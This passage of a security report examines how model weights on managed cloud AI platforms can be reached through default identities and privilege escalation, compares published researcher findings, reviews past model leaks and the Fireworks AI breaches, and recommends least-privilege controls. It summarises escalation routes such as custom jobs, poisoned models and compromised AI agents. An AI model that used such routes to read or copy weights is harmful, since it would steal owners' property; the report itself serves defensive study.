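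Attackers needed no existing privileges to exploit the two Foundry flaws, so the fault was in Microsoft's own checks rather than in an overly broad role held by a customer. Microsoft said it had already fixed the May flaw and the Azure OpenAI flaw, and that customers did not need to act. Microsoft did not explain in its notices which identity an attacker would have gained or whether that identity could read any models.

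### The findings compared

None of the researchers in the table reported copying a language model's weights. A "Yes" in the table means that the identity could read a place where customers commonly keep weights. Unit 42's ModeLeak is better evidence of actual theft, because its researchers copied the files.

| Finding | Starting permission | Identity gained | What it could read | Model files within reach? | Provider's response |
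|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shparaga and Hasson on Ray | Read-only Viewer role | Custom Code Service Agent | Storage, BigQuery and logs | Yes | "Working as intended" |
| Shparaga and Hasson on Agent Engine | Update an AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Storage, chats and memories | Yes | "Working as intended" |
| Unit 42 on Agent Engine | Deploy an AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | All the project's storage and some of Google's private files | Yes | Revised the documentation and recommended custom accounts |
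| Aqua Security on SageMaker | Use a notebook, or trick a user into importing a malicious model | Default execution role | Every bucket in the account | Yes | Narrowed the default role |
| Grzelak on SageMaker | Change a notebook's startup settings | The notebook's execution role | Whatever that role allows | Depends on the role | No answer before publication |
| Unit 42 on AgentCore | Control one AI agent | Role created by the starter toolkit | Container images and agents' memories | Only if an image contains them | Warned against production use |
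| Orca Security on Azure Machine Learning | Read and write the workspace's storage | The machine's identity or its creator's | Secrets, and in one test the whole subscription | Yes, sometimes without escalating | Called it intended but changed how jobs load code |
| NetSPI on Azure Machine Learning | Read-only Reader role | Holder of the storage keys, then whoever runs the notebook | The workspace's storage | Yes, if the workspace stores them there | Fixed it |

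### What the two sides disagree about

The researchers' argument applies most clearly to the read-only roles, and it has four steps:

1. An administrator who grants a read-only role intends its holder to look at things and change nothing.
2. The holder can gain write access using only what the role provides.
3. Gaining permissions beyond those the owner intended is privilege escalation.
4. A default that permits this is a defect, even if the documentation describes it.

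Google has not disputed that a viewer could get write access, and the definition of privilege escalation is standard. The disagreement is over what the administrator intended and how much the documentation counts against calling this a defect.

When a role is called Viewer or Reader, it is clear enough what an administrator means to allow, but the intention is less clear in the other findings. An administrator who lets someone update an AI agent presumably expects that person's code to run, and code on a cloud machine runs under the machine's identity. That identity can probably read more than the administrator expects.

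Google gives some warning in its documentation. It calls permission to create custom training jobs "highly privileged" and states that service agents' permissions can include read access to all stored files and BigQuery data in the project.

But that doesn't help much with Ray, because a viewer doesn't create anything. To see the danger, the administrator would have to know that the project had a Ray cluster, which identity the cluster used, and that the console would let a viewer control it. Unit 42 says more generally that documented behaviour can still have security implications that are not obvious. Google added some of its explanation only after Unit 42's report, so earlier customers had less information.

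### The providers' case

Under the principle of shared responsibility, a cloud provider secures the platform and its customers secure what they set up there. Responsibility for a default identity is less clear, because the provider chose it and the customer accepted it, often without seeing it.

The public explanations are brief, so the best case for the providers must also draw on their documentation. It rests on three claims: the service needs access to work, the customer grants the first permission, and the customer can replace the default identity.

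Default identities need access to storage, and the provider can't know in advance which bucket a job will use. According to Google Cloud, the service agent for tuning can read, change and delete stored files across the project. With a narrower default, many customers' first job would fail with a permission error. Aqua Security notes that software projects often grant broad access for this reason.

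A service that needs access to some buckets doesn't need access to all of them. AWS showed this when it limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup. Customers who keep data elsewhere have to grant access themselves, which is a minor inconvenience. Need is an even weaker justification for Ray's default permissions, because the cluster may need to read storage but can do so without giving a viewer control of the head node.

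The claim that the customer granted the first permission fits Grzelak's finding well, and updates to an AI agent fairly well, because in both cases the customer chose to let someone change code. Google Cloud also tells customers that users share control of all the resources they can access, so if one person registers a model, every other authorised user in the project can change or delete it. On this view, the project is the boundary, and a company that wants to keep two groups apart should give them separate projects.

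Microsoft drew a similar boundary around the workspace and its storage account. Orca Security replied that its code had gone outside that boundary, first to a key vault elsewhere and then to the whole subscription. The key vault is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had themselves given the machine's identity access to it. The subscription is much stronger evidence, because single sign-on, which Microsoft had turned on by default, let the code act as the machine's creator. Someone who grants access to a storage account would hardly expect to hand over an Owner's powers.

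Replacing the default identity is good advice, and it would greatly reduce what a thief could read. But the customer has to know that the default exists, which is easy to miss in Google's console. Replacing it also does not prevent the privilege escalation. If a customer could attach a narrower account to a Ray cluster, a viewer who controlled the head node would still get that account's permissions, which would be more than the viewer should have.

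Customers also can't change some settings. Unit 42 found that they could not edit the scopes on Agent Engine. For most resources on Google's AI platform, customers can control access only for a whole project, folder or organization, not for individual resources. Google Cloud makes exceptions for a few resource types, including entries in the model registry.

### How many customers keep the defaults

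If nearly all customers replaced the default identities, the dispute would hardly matter in practice, but none of the reports on these findings includes a count of how many do.

The available figures come from security vendors and measure platform adoption, not how many customers keep the default permissions. Orca Security reports from its own data that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning. Shparaga and Hasson write that 98% of enterprises are experimenting with or deploying infrastructure such as Vertex AI. Both figures suggest that many companies could be exposed, but some of those companies may have replaced the defaults.

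AWS's emails are somewhat better evidence. AWS can see its customers' roles and wrote to the affected customers, so at least some still had the broad versions. Aqua's report doesn't give the number.

A default identity also matters more when several programs share it. Silverfort, an identity security company, warns in a guide that Google's default configuration uses a single identity for all the AI agents in a project. If a company runs ten agents this way, an attacker who takes over any one of them gets the permissions Google considered sufficient for all ten.

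A useful survey would count the projects where a default identity is still attached and someone other than an administrator can reach it. The providers have the data to do this. A security vendor could do it for its own customers, though companies that buy security software are probably more careful than average.

### Which of these are defects

Researchers and providers both have an interest in whether a default is called a defect. The researchers' employers all sell security products or services, and finding a defect in a famous platform brings them better publicity than advising customers to check their settings. A provider that acknowledges a defect may have to fix it urgently, issue a public notice and pay the researcher. Whether a default was called a defect is therefore less informative than what the provider changed.

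The Ray finding looks like a defect. The role's name and ordinary use both indicate that its holder should only be able to view things, and Google could remove viewers' access to the interactive session without affecting what the cluster needs to do. Microsoft treated a very similar problem as a defect when it stopped Readers from obtaining storage keys. Google's answer may not have been final, since the company had passed the report to its product team.

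Microsoft also fixed a flaw in a role outside its machine-learning platform, the Agent ID Administrator role in Entra, its identity service. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes how researchers at Silverfort found that the role let its holders modify identities unrelated to AI agents. If one of those identities had high privileges, the holder could take over the customer's whole Entra tenant, which is the customer's own directory of identities. Microsoft fixed the flaw in all its clouds on April 9, 2026, less than six weeks after the report, and paid a bounty, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused*.

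The defaults on Agent Engine, SageMaker and AgentCore are harder to call defects in the same sense, because the permission checks worked as designed. "Bad defaults" is a better description, since each gave a program far more access than a typical task requires, and the providers themselves advise against this. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that overly broad role assignments can lead to privilege escalation and tells customers to scope each agent's permissions tightly. It would be reasonable to hold a provider's defaults to the same standard. Grzelak's finding is different again, since it would be fairly harmless if the notebook's role had narrow permissions.

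Whether the broad permissions count as a defect does not change what a thief can copy from an exposed bucket, but it does affect how the company whose model is stored there learns of the exposure. A customer may hear about a defect through a security notice, but a change to the documentation reaches only people who reread it.

### What has changed since

| Default | Change after the report | What remains |
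|---|---|---|
| Identity of Ray clusters | None in the documented identity | Ray code still uses the Custom Code Service Agent |
| Identity of AI agents on Google | An optional identity for each agent | Agents without it use a service agent or service account |
| SageMaker quick-setup role | Narrowed to buckets created during setup | Customers have to narrow older roles |
| AgentCore toolkit role | A warning in the documentation | Customers have to write their own role for production |
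| Code for Azure Machine Learning jobs | Jobs use a snapshot | Someone with write access could still affect future jobs |
| Single sign-on on Azure machines | A promise to turn it off by default | Customers who want it off sooner have to do it themselves |
| Azure Reader's access to storage keys | Removed | People with write permission can still get the keys |

As of July 2026, Google Cloud still listed the Custom Code Service Agent as the default identity for Ray code, so anyone who can control a head node on the default settings still gets that agent's token. The Ray entry covers only the identity, not whether a viewer can still open a session on the head node. An administrator should test that before giving the Viewer role to an outsider.

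The biggest change is Google's new type of identity for AI agents. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, customers can give each agent its own identity when they create the agent. By default, that identity can use models and access the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. The customer has to grant any other access, including to storage buckets. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* adds that other identities can't impersonate an agent's identity and that programs don't share one by default.

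Google also ties the token to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief who copies the token and uses it elsewhere gets an error. Malicious code inside the agent could still use the token because it runs in that environment. Against an attack like Double Agents, the narrower permissions would therefore help more than tying the token, because the code could not read any buckets unless the customer had granted access to them.

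But customers have to choose this identity, and those who follow an old tutorial may not know about it. Amazon's change protects new SageMaker customers automatically, but a company that set up its account earlier and missed the email may still have a role that can read every bucket it owns.

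## Who steals model weights and what has been taken

The risk from a role that can read every bucket depends on who would want the company's models and could reach them. Past thefts are some guide to both.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, provides the framework still used for thinking about these attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, uses RAND's security levels to set targets for protecting the company's models. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights.

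### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
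| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, and used the scores to decide which defences each security level needs. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector that the defence blocks. Least privilege appears at SL1, interfaces that let employees use weights without easily copying them at SL3, and hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data at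 SL4.

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks, including those that exploit stolen credentials and misconfigured systems, but much less about physical break-ins, spies and what the strongest states can do.

### Which attackers cloud escalation suits

RAND lists privilege escalation, password cracking and exposed credentials as examples of "expanding illegitimate access". Some routes to a model on a managed platform don't fit that category. The pairings below are approximate.

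| Route to the model | Closest vector on RAND's list |
|---|---|
| A custom job that runs under a more powerful identity | Expanding illegitimate access |
| A default role that can read every bucket | Incorrect configuration or security policy |
| A second copy of the model in the provider's serving project | Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data |
| A poisoned model that an employee deploys | Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain |
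| A library that uploads a model to a stranger's bucket | Code that the company builds into its own software |
| A key held by a company that serves the model | Vendors with access to information |

Escalation through cloud permissions suits an attacker who has a foothold but little money. The permissions are documented, free tools search for paths through them, and most of those paths don't require an undisclosed software flaw. An employee starts with a foothold, as the insurer's analyst did, and an outsider with a leaked key or a stolen session is in nearly the same position. The method is therefore within reach of RAND's second and third classes of attacker. States can use it too, and an intelligence agency that can read a bucket through a carelessly configured role has no reason to use up a valuable undisclosed flaw.

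RAND excludes employees from the threats that SL2 covers, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still have no good defense against an analyst who uses a training job to steal weights. RAND expects least privilege even at SL1, which ought to help, but a company that accepts a platform's default identities may fall short of it without knowing.

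Parts of the framework are now out of date, and others never fitted this problem well. RAND ranks attackers partly by the size of their workforce. But the AI-driven intrusion that gained administrator rights on Amazon's cloud in under ten minutes suggests that a small group can now do work that once took a larger team. The boundary between the second and third classes therefore probably means less than it did in 2024. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially.

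RAND also wrote for developers of frontier models, whose weights run to terabytes. It counts that size as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to notice. A 168 MB adapter doesn't have this advantage. An insurer can use RAND's attacker classes, but it shouldn't assume that a defence designed for terabytes of weights will protect its adapters.

### Three leaks before the cloud research

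In October 2022, somebody broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI story-writing and image generation, and its image models soon appeared online. NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, an open model, so existing software needed only small changes to run them. The leak also contained hypernetworks, which are small add-on networks that, like adapters, change a model's style. Outsiders could use these too because they had the base model to attach them to. NovelAI said the intruder had entered its GitHub account and secondary repositories, but it didn't explain how.

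The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta began giving them to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta's access controls could not protect the complete copies it had already handed out.

In the third leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The model was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy was leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

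RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu. In both, the leaked copy came from someone the developer had allowed to have the model.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. Intruders breached it twice in October 2026. These breaches are the closest known case to the kind of theft researchers have demonstrated on managed platforms, although Fireworks has not explained the most important steps.

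On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account of the company's bulletins, the intruder used them to access environment variables (settings that a program reads as it runs) for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

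By November 9, after an investigation with Unit 42, Fireworks had reported in a second bulletin that the early October breach affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes this wording, and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) gives the same list. David writes "incomplete model weights" instead of "incomplete models". 杨 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights.

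It is reasonable to read this as referring to weights, since they are the essential part of a model, but "incomplete" could mean two things. It could refer to checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that training software regularly saves partway through a run. A late checkpoint usually works and may be nearly as good as the finished model. It could also mean that the intruder reached only some of a finished model's files, which normally would not run. The word 杨 uses fits checkpoints better, but that may only be a matter of translation. The quoted wording also doesn't specify whether the intruder copied the models or only had access to them.

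According to David, Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder got the internal credentials. 杨 reports that Fireworks later replaced the affected credentials and service accounts and withdrew excess privileges. Some identities therefore had more access than they needed, which is the weakness that privilege escalation exploits. But the stolen credentials may have given the intruder enough access without escalation. The public evidence points to credential theft, possibly followed by escalation.

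The other breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on October 23. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which exposed more customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day, and 杨 writes that the company saw no successful attack on its customer-facing systems after October 25.

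Fireworks linked the attacks to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny notes that this attribution is the company's own. If the attribution is right, the intruders mainly wanted access they could resell, and the models may just have been accessible with the same credentials.

The damage spread to customers through keys and data that Fireworks held for them.

| Customer | What the intruder reached |
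|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence details in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks |
| Cursor, a maker of coding software | A bucket of records from coding agents, with working credentials inside |
| Notion, a maker of workplace software | Chat transcripts from under 1% of workspaces |

State filings on the Uber theft covered nearly 7,900 people by mid-November, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and started to contain it, and Uber heard about it on October 9. Cursor says in *An update on our recent security incident* that the attacker obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. According to David, credentials in the bucket led to a tampered coding extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. Notion cut its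 connection to Fireworks on November 3 and deleted its data there the next day, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

None of these customers reported losing a model. But when a company gives a serving company a key to its own bucket of tuned models, it adds an edge to its permission graph that starts outside the company, and an audit of its employees' roles would not find that risk.

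According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intrusion into its systems in July 2026 reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### What a complete model is worth

RAND names only two things a thief needs to run stolen weights: the computing power to answer prompts and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and sometimes possible to infer from them.

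The architecture of a fine-tuned copy of an open model is public, and the software to run it is free. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB, which fits in the memory of one data-centre processor. Compression reduces quality somewhat, though the compressed version of Miqu still attracted many users.

A rival might want an insurer's claims model for its capabilities, but the model is probably worth more to a fraudster. A fraudster with a private copy can keep revising a false claim until the model accepts it, then submit only the final version, so the insurer's logs would show just one plausible claim.

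### What an adapter is worth without its base model

Unit 42 warned that a thief who stole a company's adapters could replicate its tuning, and that the training data could leak. Replication is straightforward if the base model is open, since the thief can download it.

If the base model is closed, the thief lacks both the weights W and the input x in the formula Wx + BAx. Earlier layers of the base model compute x from the prompt, so the thief can't produce it without them. Replication would then require some way to attach the adapter to the closed model, for example through a provider that lets customers load adapters made elsewhere.

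Even a useless adapter reveals something about the base model. B has m rows and A has n columns, so the matrix sizes show the width of each adapted layer, and the number of matrices gives a lower bound on the number of layers. An adapter stored in the usual form would thus reveal, without any queries, the kind of number that Carlini and colleagues had to query models to obtain. That loss falls on the developer of the base model, not on the customer whose adapter it was.

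The evidence on training data is more mixed. *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) tested several fine-tuning methods against known attacks for extracting the training text. Models in which only the final layer had changed were the most vulnerable, and models with small adapters were less so. These adapters were not the low-rank kind, but the result makes sense because a small set of weights has less room to store text word for word.

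A less vulnerable model can still leak information about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested low-rank adapters on language models with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attacks ranked the two correctly up to 77.5% of the time under cautious training settings, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the attacks compared the tuned model's behaviour with the base model's, so a thief would need both models to use them. The thief must also already have a text to test. Somebody holding a stolen file of insurance claims could check whether the insurer had trained on them, but couldn't use this method to recover claims they didn't have.

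An adapter alone can still reveal some facts about its training data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) used only an adapter's weights to estimate how many images an image model had been tuned on, with an average error of 0.36 images in the best case. The method doesn't reveal what the images contain. It also learns from other adapters whose training sets are known, and a thief would have trouble collecting those for a closed model whose adapters nobody can export.

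Unit 42's warning about sensitive data is therefore plausible when the base model is open, though a small adapter is unlikely to yield whole documents. When the base model is closed, the published attacks give little reason to expect that a thief could recover a support transcript from the adapter file. A company that trained on medical or legal records might still not want to rely on attacks remaining this weak.

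### How many thefts used privilege escalation

| Case | What got out | Route | Escalation through cloud permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Image models and code | Break-in to code repositories | Unknown |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Somebody shared an authorised copy | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed complete weights | A customer's employee | No |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Access to "incomplete models"; copying unconfirmed | Stolen internal credentials | Unknown |

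None of these cases is a confirmed theft by the method researchers demonstrated on managed platforms. The NovelAI and Fireworks cases may have involved something similar, but neither company has explained enough to tell.

The list is biased towards thefts that were bound to become public. The first three are known because somebody posted the files on the internet. A competitor or an intelligence agency would keep quiet, and the owner would still have the original. If the thief used valid credentials, even a company with alerts may notice nothing. Uber had alerts on the environment it built for Fireworks, and David reports that they never fired.

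A company that has an adapter stolen but no personal data may have no legal duty to tell the public. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the intruder took personal information, which American breach laws cover.

How much to conclude from silence depends on how likely a theft would be to become known. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of news, that somebody stole a particular company's model last year, and d the probability that the theft would have become public if it happened. If there is no news, the probability of a theft is

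p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a company initially puts the probability that its weights have been stolen at 10%, and nine in ten thefts become public, the absence of any news lowers that probability to about 1.1%. If only two in ten become public, the probability falls to 8.2%, so the absence of news provides almost no evidence that the weights are safe.

For ordinary criminals, d is probably fairly high. They make money by selling, extorting or boasting, all of which leave traces, and companies hire outside investigators who like to publish their findings. Google and Mandiant described several LLMjacking cases from 2026. If these investigators had often found criminals copying model weights, they would have had good reason to report that too. Reselling access pays immediately, while a stolen support chatbot is hard to sell, so criminals probably rarely steal weights at present.

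For states and careful competitors, d is much lower. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered in a system for years, and that many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The lack of a known case is therefore decent evidence that criminals rarely commit this kind of theft, but very weak evidence that no government has. The Fireworks bulletins are a reason for caution even about criminals. The company first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then within a month reported access to "incomplete models", which it found only because investigators kept looking.

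## Limiting what each identity may do

A thief who steals a credential can copy only what the credential's identity can read, either directly or by acting as other identities. A company can decide in advance how much a thief would gain from each identity, even though it can't prevent every key theft or poisoned model.

Each identity's permissions should follow the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because an auditor has to check only the few programs that had the misused privilege.

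Two of the paper's seven other principles help explain why default identities on AI platforms are a problem. One is fail-safe defaults, which means that nobody has access until somebody grants it. Mistakes then come to light quickly, because a program that lacks a permission it needs stops working and its owner complains. A service agent that can read too many buckets keeps working, so nobody reports the excess access. The other principle is to minimise the mechanisms that users share, since anything shared can carry information between them. A default identity that runs every training job in a project is one such mechanism.

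### An account for each workload

On Google Cloud, a customer can create a service account, grant it the roles one workload needs, and specify it when starting a training job or deploying a model. Google gives the example of a project where many users can launch jobs, but each user's jobs can read only a particular bucket or table.

A custom account must have permission to read only the bucket it needs, because one that can read storage across the whole project is no safer than the default account. Aqua Security likewise advises Amazon cloud customers to restrict each service role to the buckets it requires.

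Giving the company's own jobs narrow custom accounts does not restrict a job created by an attacker. Whoever starts a job chooses its account, and a job with no account named runs as the Custom Code Service Agent. An attacker who can create jobs can therefore leave the field empty and read the whole project. In Unit 42's ModeLeak test, this default agent also had permission to issue tokens for other service accounts, so the attacker might have been able to use the narrow accounts too.

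Google has a setting that closes this gap on persistent resources, which are machines, including Ray clusters, that stay available between jobs. According to Google Cloud, turning it on requires every workload on those machines to run under a custom account. For ordinary jobs, it is safer to keep valuable models where the default agent has no access.

Customers can give each AI agent its own identity, using a feature Google introduced after the Double Agents research. This identity starts with no access to buckets, and customers can create it and set its permissions before deploying any code. Google Cloud also describes a "principal access boundary", which limits an identity to certain resources, such as one folder of projects, whatever other permissions it has. If somebody later grants the agent too broad a role by mistake, the agent still can't read a production model outside that folder.

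Narrowing token scopes adds little protection, because Google's scopes can't limit a token to a particular bucket. Removing any scope that lets a token manage other identities is still worthwhile, as the Ray case showed.

Amazon and Microsoft have close equivalents to most of these controls.

| Control | Google | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for one workload | Custom service account or agent identity | Execution role | Managed identity |
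| Permission to attach that identity | Permission to act as the account | PassRole | Permission to assign the managed identity |
| Smallest practical storage grant | A bucket | A bucket, or part of one | A container within a storage account |
| Boundary between test and production | Project | Account | Subscription, or a workspace with its own storage |

### Separate projects for testing and production

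Google's default agents can read storage in their own project from the start, but according to Google Cloud, they can read a bucket in another project only if someone grants them a role there. The project boundary therefore provides the fail-safe default that is missing inside a project. If the production weights are in their own project, and nobody has given the test project's identities a role in it, a test job can't read the weights, whichever account the attacker picks.

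The separation probably extends to Google's side, since the tenant project that Unit 42 found for tuning served only one customer project. Models deployed from another customer project should therefore be out of reach, although Unit 42 didn't test this.

Separating the test and production projects doesn't protect the weights if a copy remains in the test project. If data scientists train the production model there and then copy it to production, any test job can still read the original. Either the final training run has to happen in the production project or somebody has to delete the original.

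When a customer has to copy a model to another project, Google lets them choose a custom account to do the copying. That account must belong to the destination project, so a production account can read from the test project without any test account needing access to production.

### Who may run code, and whose code

Anyone with permission to create a job, deploy a model, update an AI agent or change a notebook's startup code can run code under another identity. A company should therefore keep one short list of people who may do any of these things in production.

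Read-only users may belong on that list without anyone realising it. Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to check who has the Viewer role and to limit permissions on persistent resources to people who need computing access. An outside auditor could have a custom role without those permissions.

An authorized person can still lose a password. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys where feasible, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident or breach of trust can compromise the protected information. On a model platform, one person could submit a deployment and another approve it.

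Reviewing an outside model before deployment means checking who published it, which container image it uses, whether it comes with scripts, and whether its files can run code when loaded. Unit 42 recommends reviewing AI agents as rigorously as new production code, including checking their permissions and running a controlled security test. Kellas and colleagues fooled scanners, and reviewers will miss things too, so a new model should first run somewhere with nothing valuable to steal.

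If malicious code runs, it will probably request a token from the metadata service. A customer can try to prevent this by running untrusted code in a sandbox. Google Cloud says it made its sandboxes for untrusted shell commands generally available on September 9, 2026. A team that uses one to inspect a model should check whether code inside the sandbox can obtain an identity.

Cutting off the metadata service doesn't work for training jobs, which need a token to read their data. A serving container may not need a token after it has loaded its weights, but Google runs those machines, so only Google could cut it off there.

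### Tying a service to the right customer

A cloud service works for many customers, and one customer might get it to use another's role. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. On Amazon's cloud, customers can add a condition to a role so that a service may use it only when acting for a particular account.

The same idea applies to buckets. After Aqua Security's report, AWS changed its Cloud Development Kit, a tool for setting up cloud resources from code, to upload its files only to buckets in the user's own account. Google's ownership check, which ended the Pickle in the Middle attack, does the same for model uploads.

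### A claims team, before and after

Saltzer and Schroeder asked, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" They noted that answering this requires checking whether O'Hara could change who has access, or who may make that change, as well as looking up O'Hara's own access.

In this hypothetical example, an insurer's claims team on Google's platform has an administrator, a release manager and four data scientists. It has a production model that assesses claims, a test environment, and an outside model from a public site that it wants to try. It doesn't use Ray or AI agents. The default identities are assumed to have the access Unit 42 found.

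At first, everything is in one project. The data scientists have no direct access to the production bucket, but they can create training jobs that run as the Custom Code Service Agent. The outside model runs under the same default prediction account as the production model.

The team then makes these changes:

- It moves the production model to a new project, where only the administrator and the release manager can create jobs or deploy models, and deletes the old copies.
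- It gives production training its own account, which can read the training data and write new model files but can't read existing ones.
- It runs the outside model in the test project, under an account that can read only that model's files.

| Identity | Can it read the production weights before? | After? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Yes | Yes |
| Release manager | Yes | Yes |
| Four data scientists | Yes, through a training job | No |
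| Google's main service agent for the platform | Yes | Only the production project's |
| Custom Code Service Agent | Yes | Only the production project's |
| Default prediction account | Yes | Only the production project's |
| New account for production training | Did not exist | No |
| New account for the outside model | Did not exist | No |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** |

The total understates the improvement. Before the changes, the outside model's publisher had no identity in the insurer's cloud but could still have read the weights by hiding code in the model. Three of the five remaining identities are Google's, and only the administrator and the release manager can run code under them.

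The release manager still has to read the data scientists' training code before running it in production. The training account can't open older models, but code in the job could send out the new model's weights.

### The published cases against the controls

In the next table, "Breaks" means the control would have kept the attacker from any model they weren't already entitled to read. "Reduces" means the attacker would have reached fewer models, or fewer people could have carried out the attack. A question mark means the result depends on a condition explained below.

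| Case | Own account, named buckets | Separate projects | Few people can run code | Narrow scopes | Tie to the right customer | Metadata limits | Review of outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak: custom job | Breaks? | Reduces | Reduces | None | None | None | None |
| ModeLeak: poisoned model | Breaks? | Reduces | Reduces | None | None | Breaks? | Breaks? |
| Viewer on a Ray cluster | Reduces | Reduces | Breaks? | Reduces | None | None | None |
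| AI agents on Agent Engine | Breaks? | Reduces | Reduces | None | None | None | Reduces |
| SageMaker's default role | Breaks | Reduces | Reduces | None | None | None | Reduces |
| SageMaker notebook startup code | Reduces | Reduces | Breaks | None | None | None | None |
| Azure job scripts | Reduces | Reduces | Breaks | None | None | None | None |
| Azure storage keys | None | Reduces | Breaks? | None | None | None | None |
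| Pickle in the Middle | Reduces | Reduces | None | None | Breaks | Reduces? | None |

The table leaves out AgentCore and the SageMaker signing flaws, because nobody showed that an attacker could read another model's weights through them.

**Own account.** This control works against the custom job only if the attacker can't choose the default agent instead. Someone who can create a new AI agent may be able to choose it too, but someone who can only update an existing agent would probably be limited to that agent's narrow identity. The control works against the poisoned model only if the company requires its data scientists to attach a narrow account.

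On Azure, limiting the permissions of the machine's identity would have helped less, because Orca's code could also act as the machine's creator. It also would not have restricted the storage keys, which give access to the whole storage account regardless of any identity's permissions.

**Few people can run code.** The Ray and storage-key attacks both began with a read-only role. This control would have stopped them only if the company had known that people with such a role could end up running code.

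Blocking the metadata service in the serving container would have stopped the poisoned model and Hadad's malicious file from getting a token, but customers can't make that change. Even with the block, the attacker in Hadad's scenario would have kept the model that the victim uploaded.

A reviewer who compared the poisoned model's container image with the original would have noticed the change, but one who only tested the model's answers might have missed it.

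Separate projects would have reduced the loss in every row, though they would not have stopped any of the attacks. If a company can manage only one control, I would still choose this one, because the company doesn't need to know in advance which role or default will turn out to be dangerous.

### What the controls cost

When permissions are tight, a training job may run for hours and then fail because it lacks permission to save its result. An engineer with a deadline will be tempted to fix this by granting the job access to all storage, and nobody will have a pressing reason to remove that access later. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem, arguing that people apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use.

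Google's access policies for AI agents, generally available since August 31, 2026, have a trial mode that shows administrators what a rule would block before they enforce it. The policies govern an agent's connections to tools, other agents and endpoints, so they don't help with a training job that reads a storage bucket.

Extra permissions do the most harm on a shared identity, because every workload that runs under it gets them. Google Cloud's *搭配 Agent Runtime 使用代理身分*, a Chinese version of its guide to agent identities, tells customers to grant each stored secret to the individual agent that needs it, not to the shared default agents.

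Separate identities avoid this, but somebody has to manage them. A company with dozens of workloads will reach Google's limit on custom accounts. For AI agents, Google suggests granting routine permissions, such as writing logs, to all the agents in a project at once, and granting data access to each agent individually.

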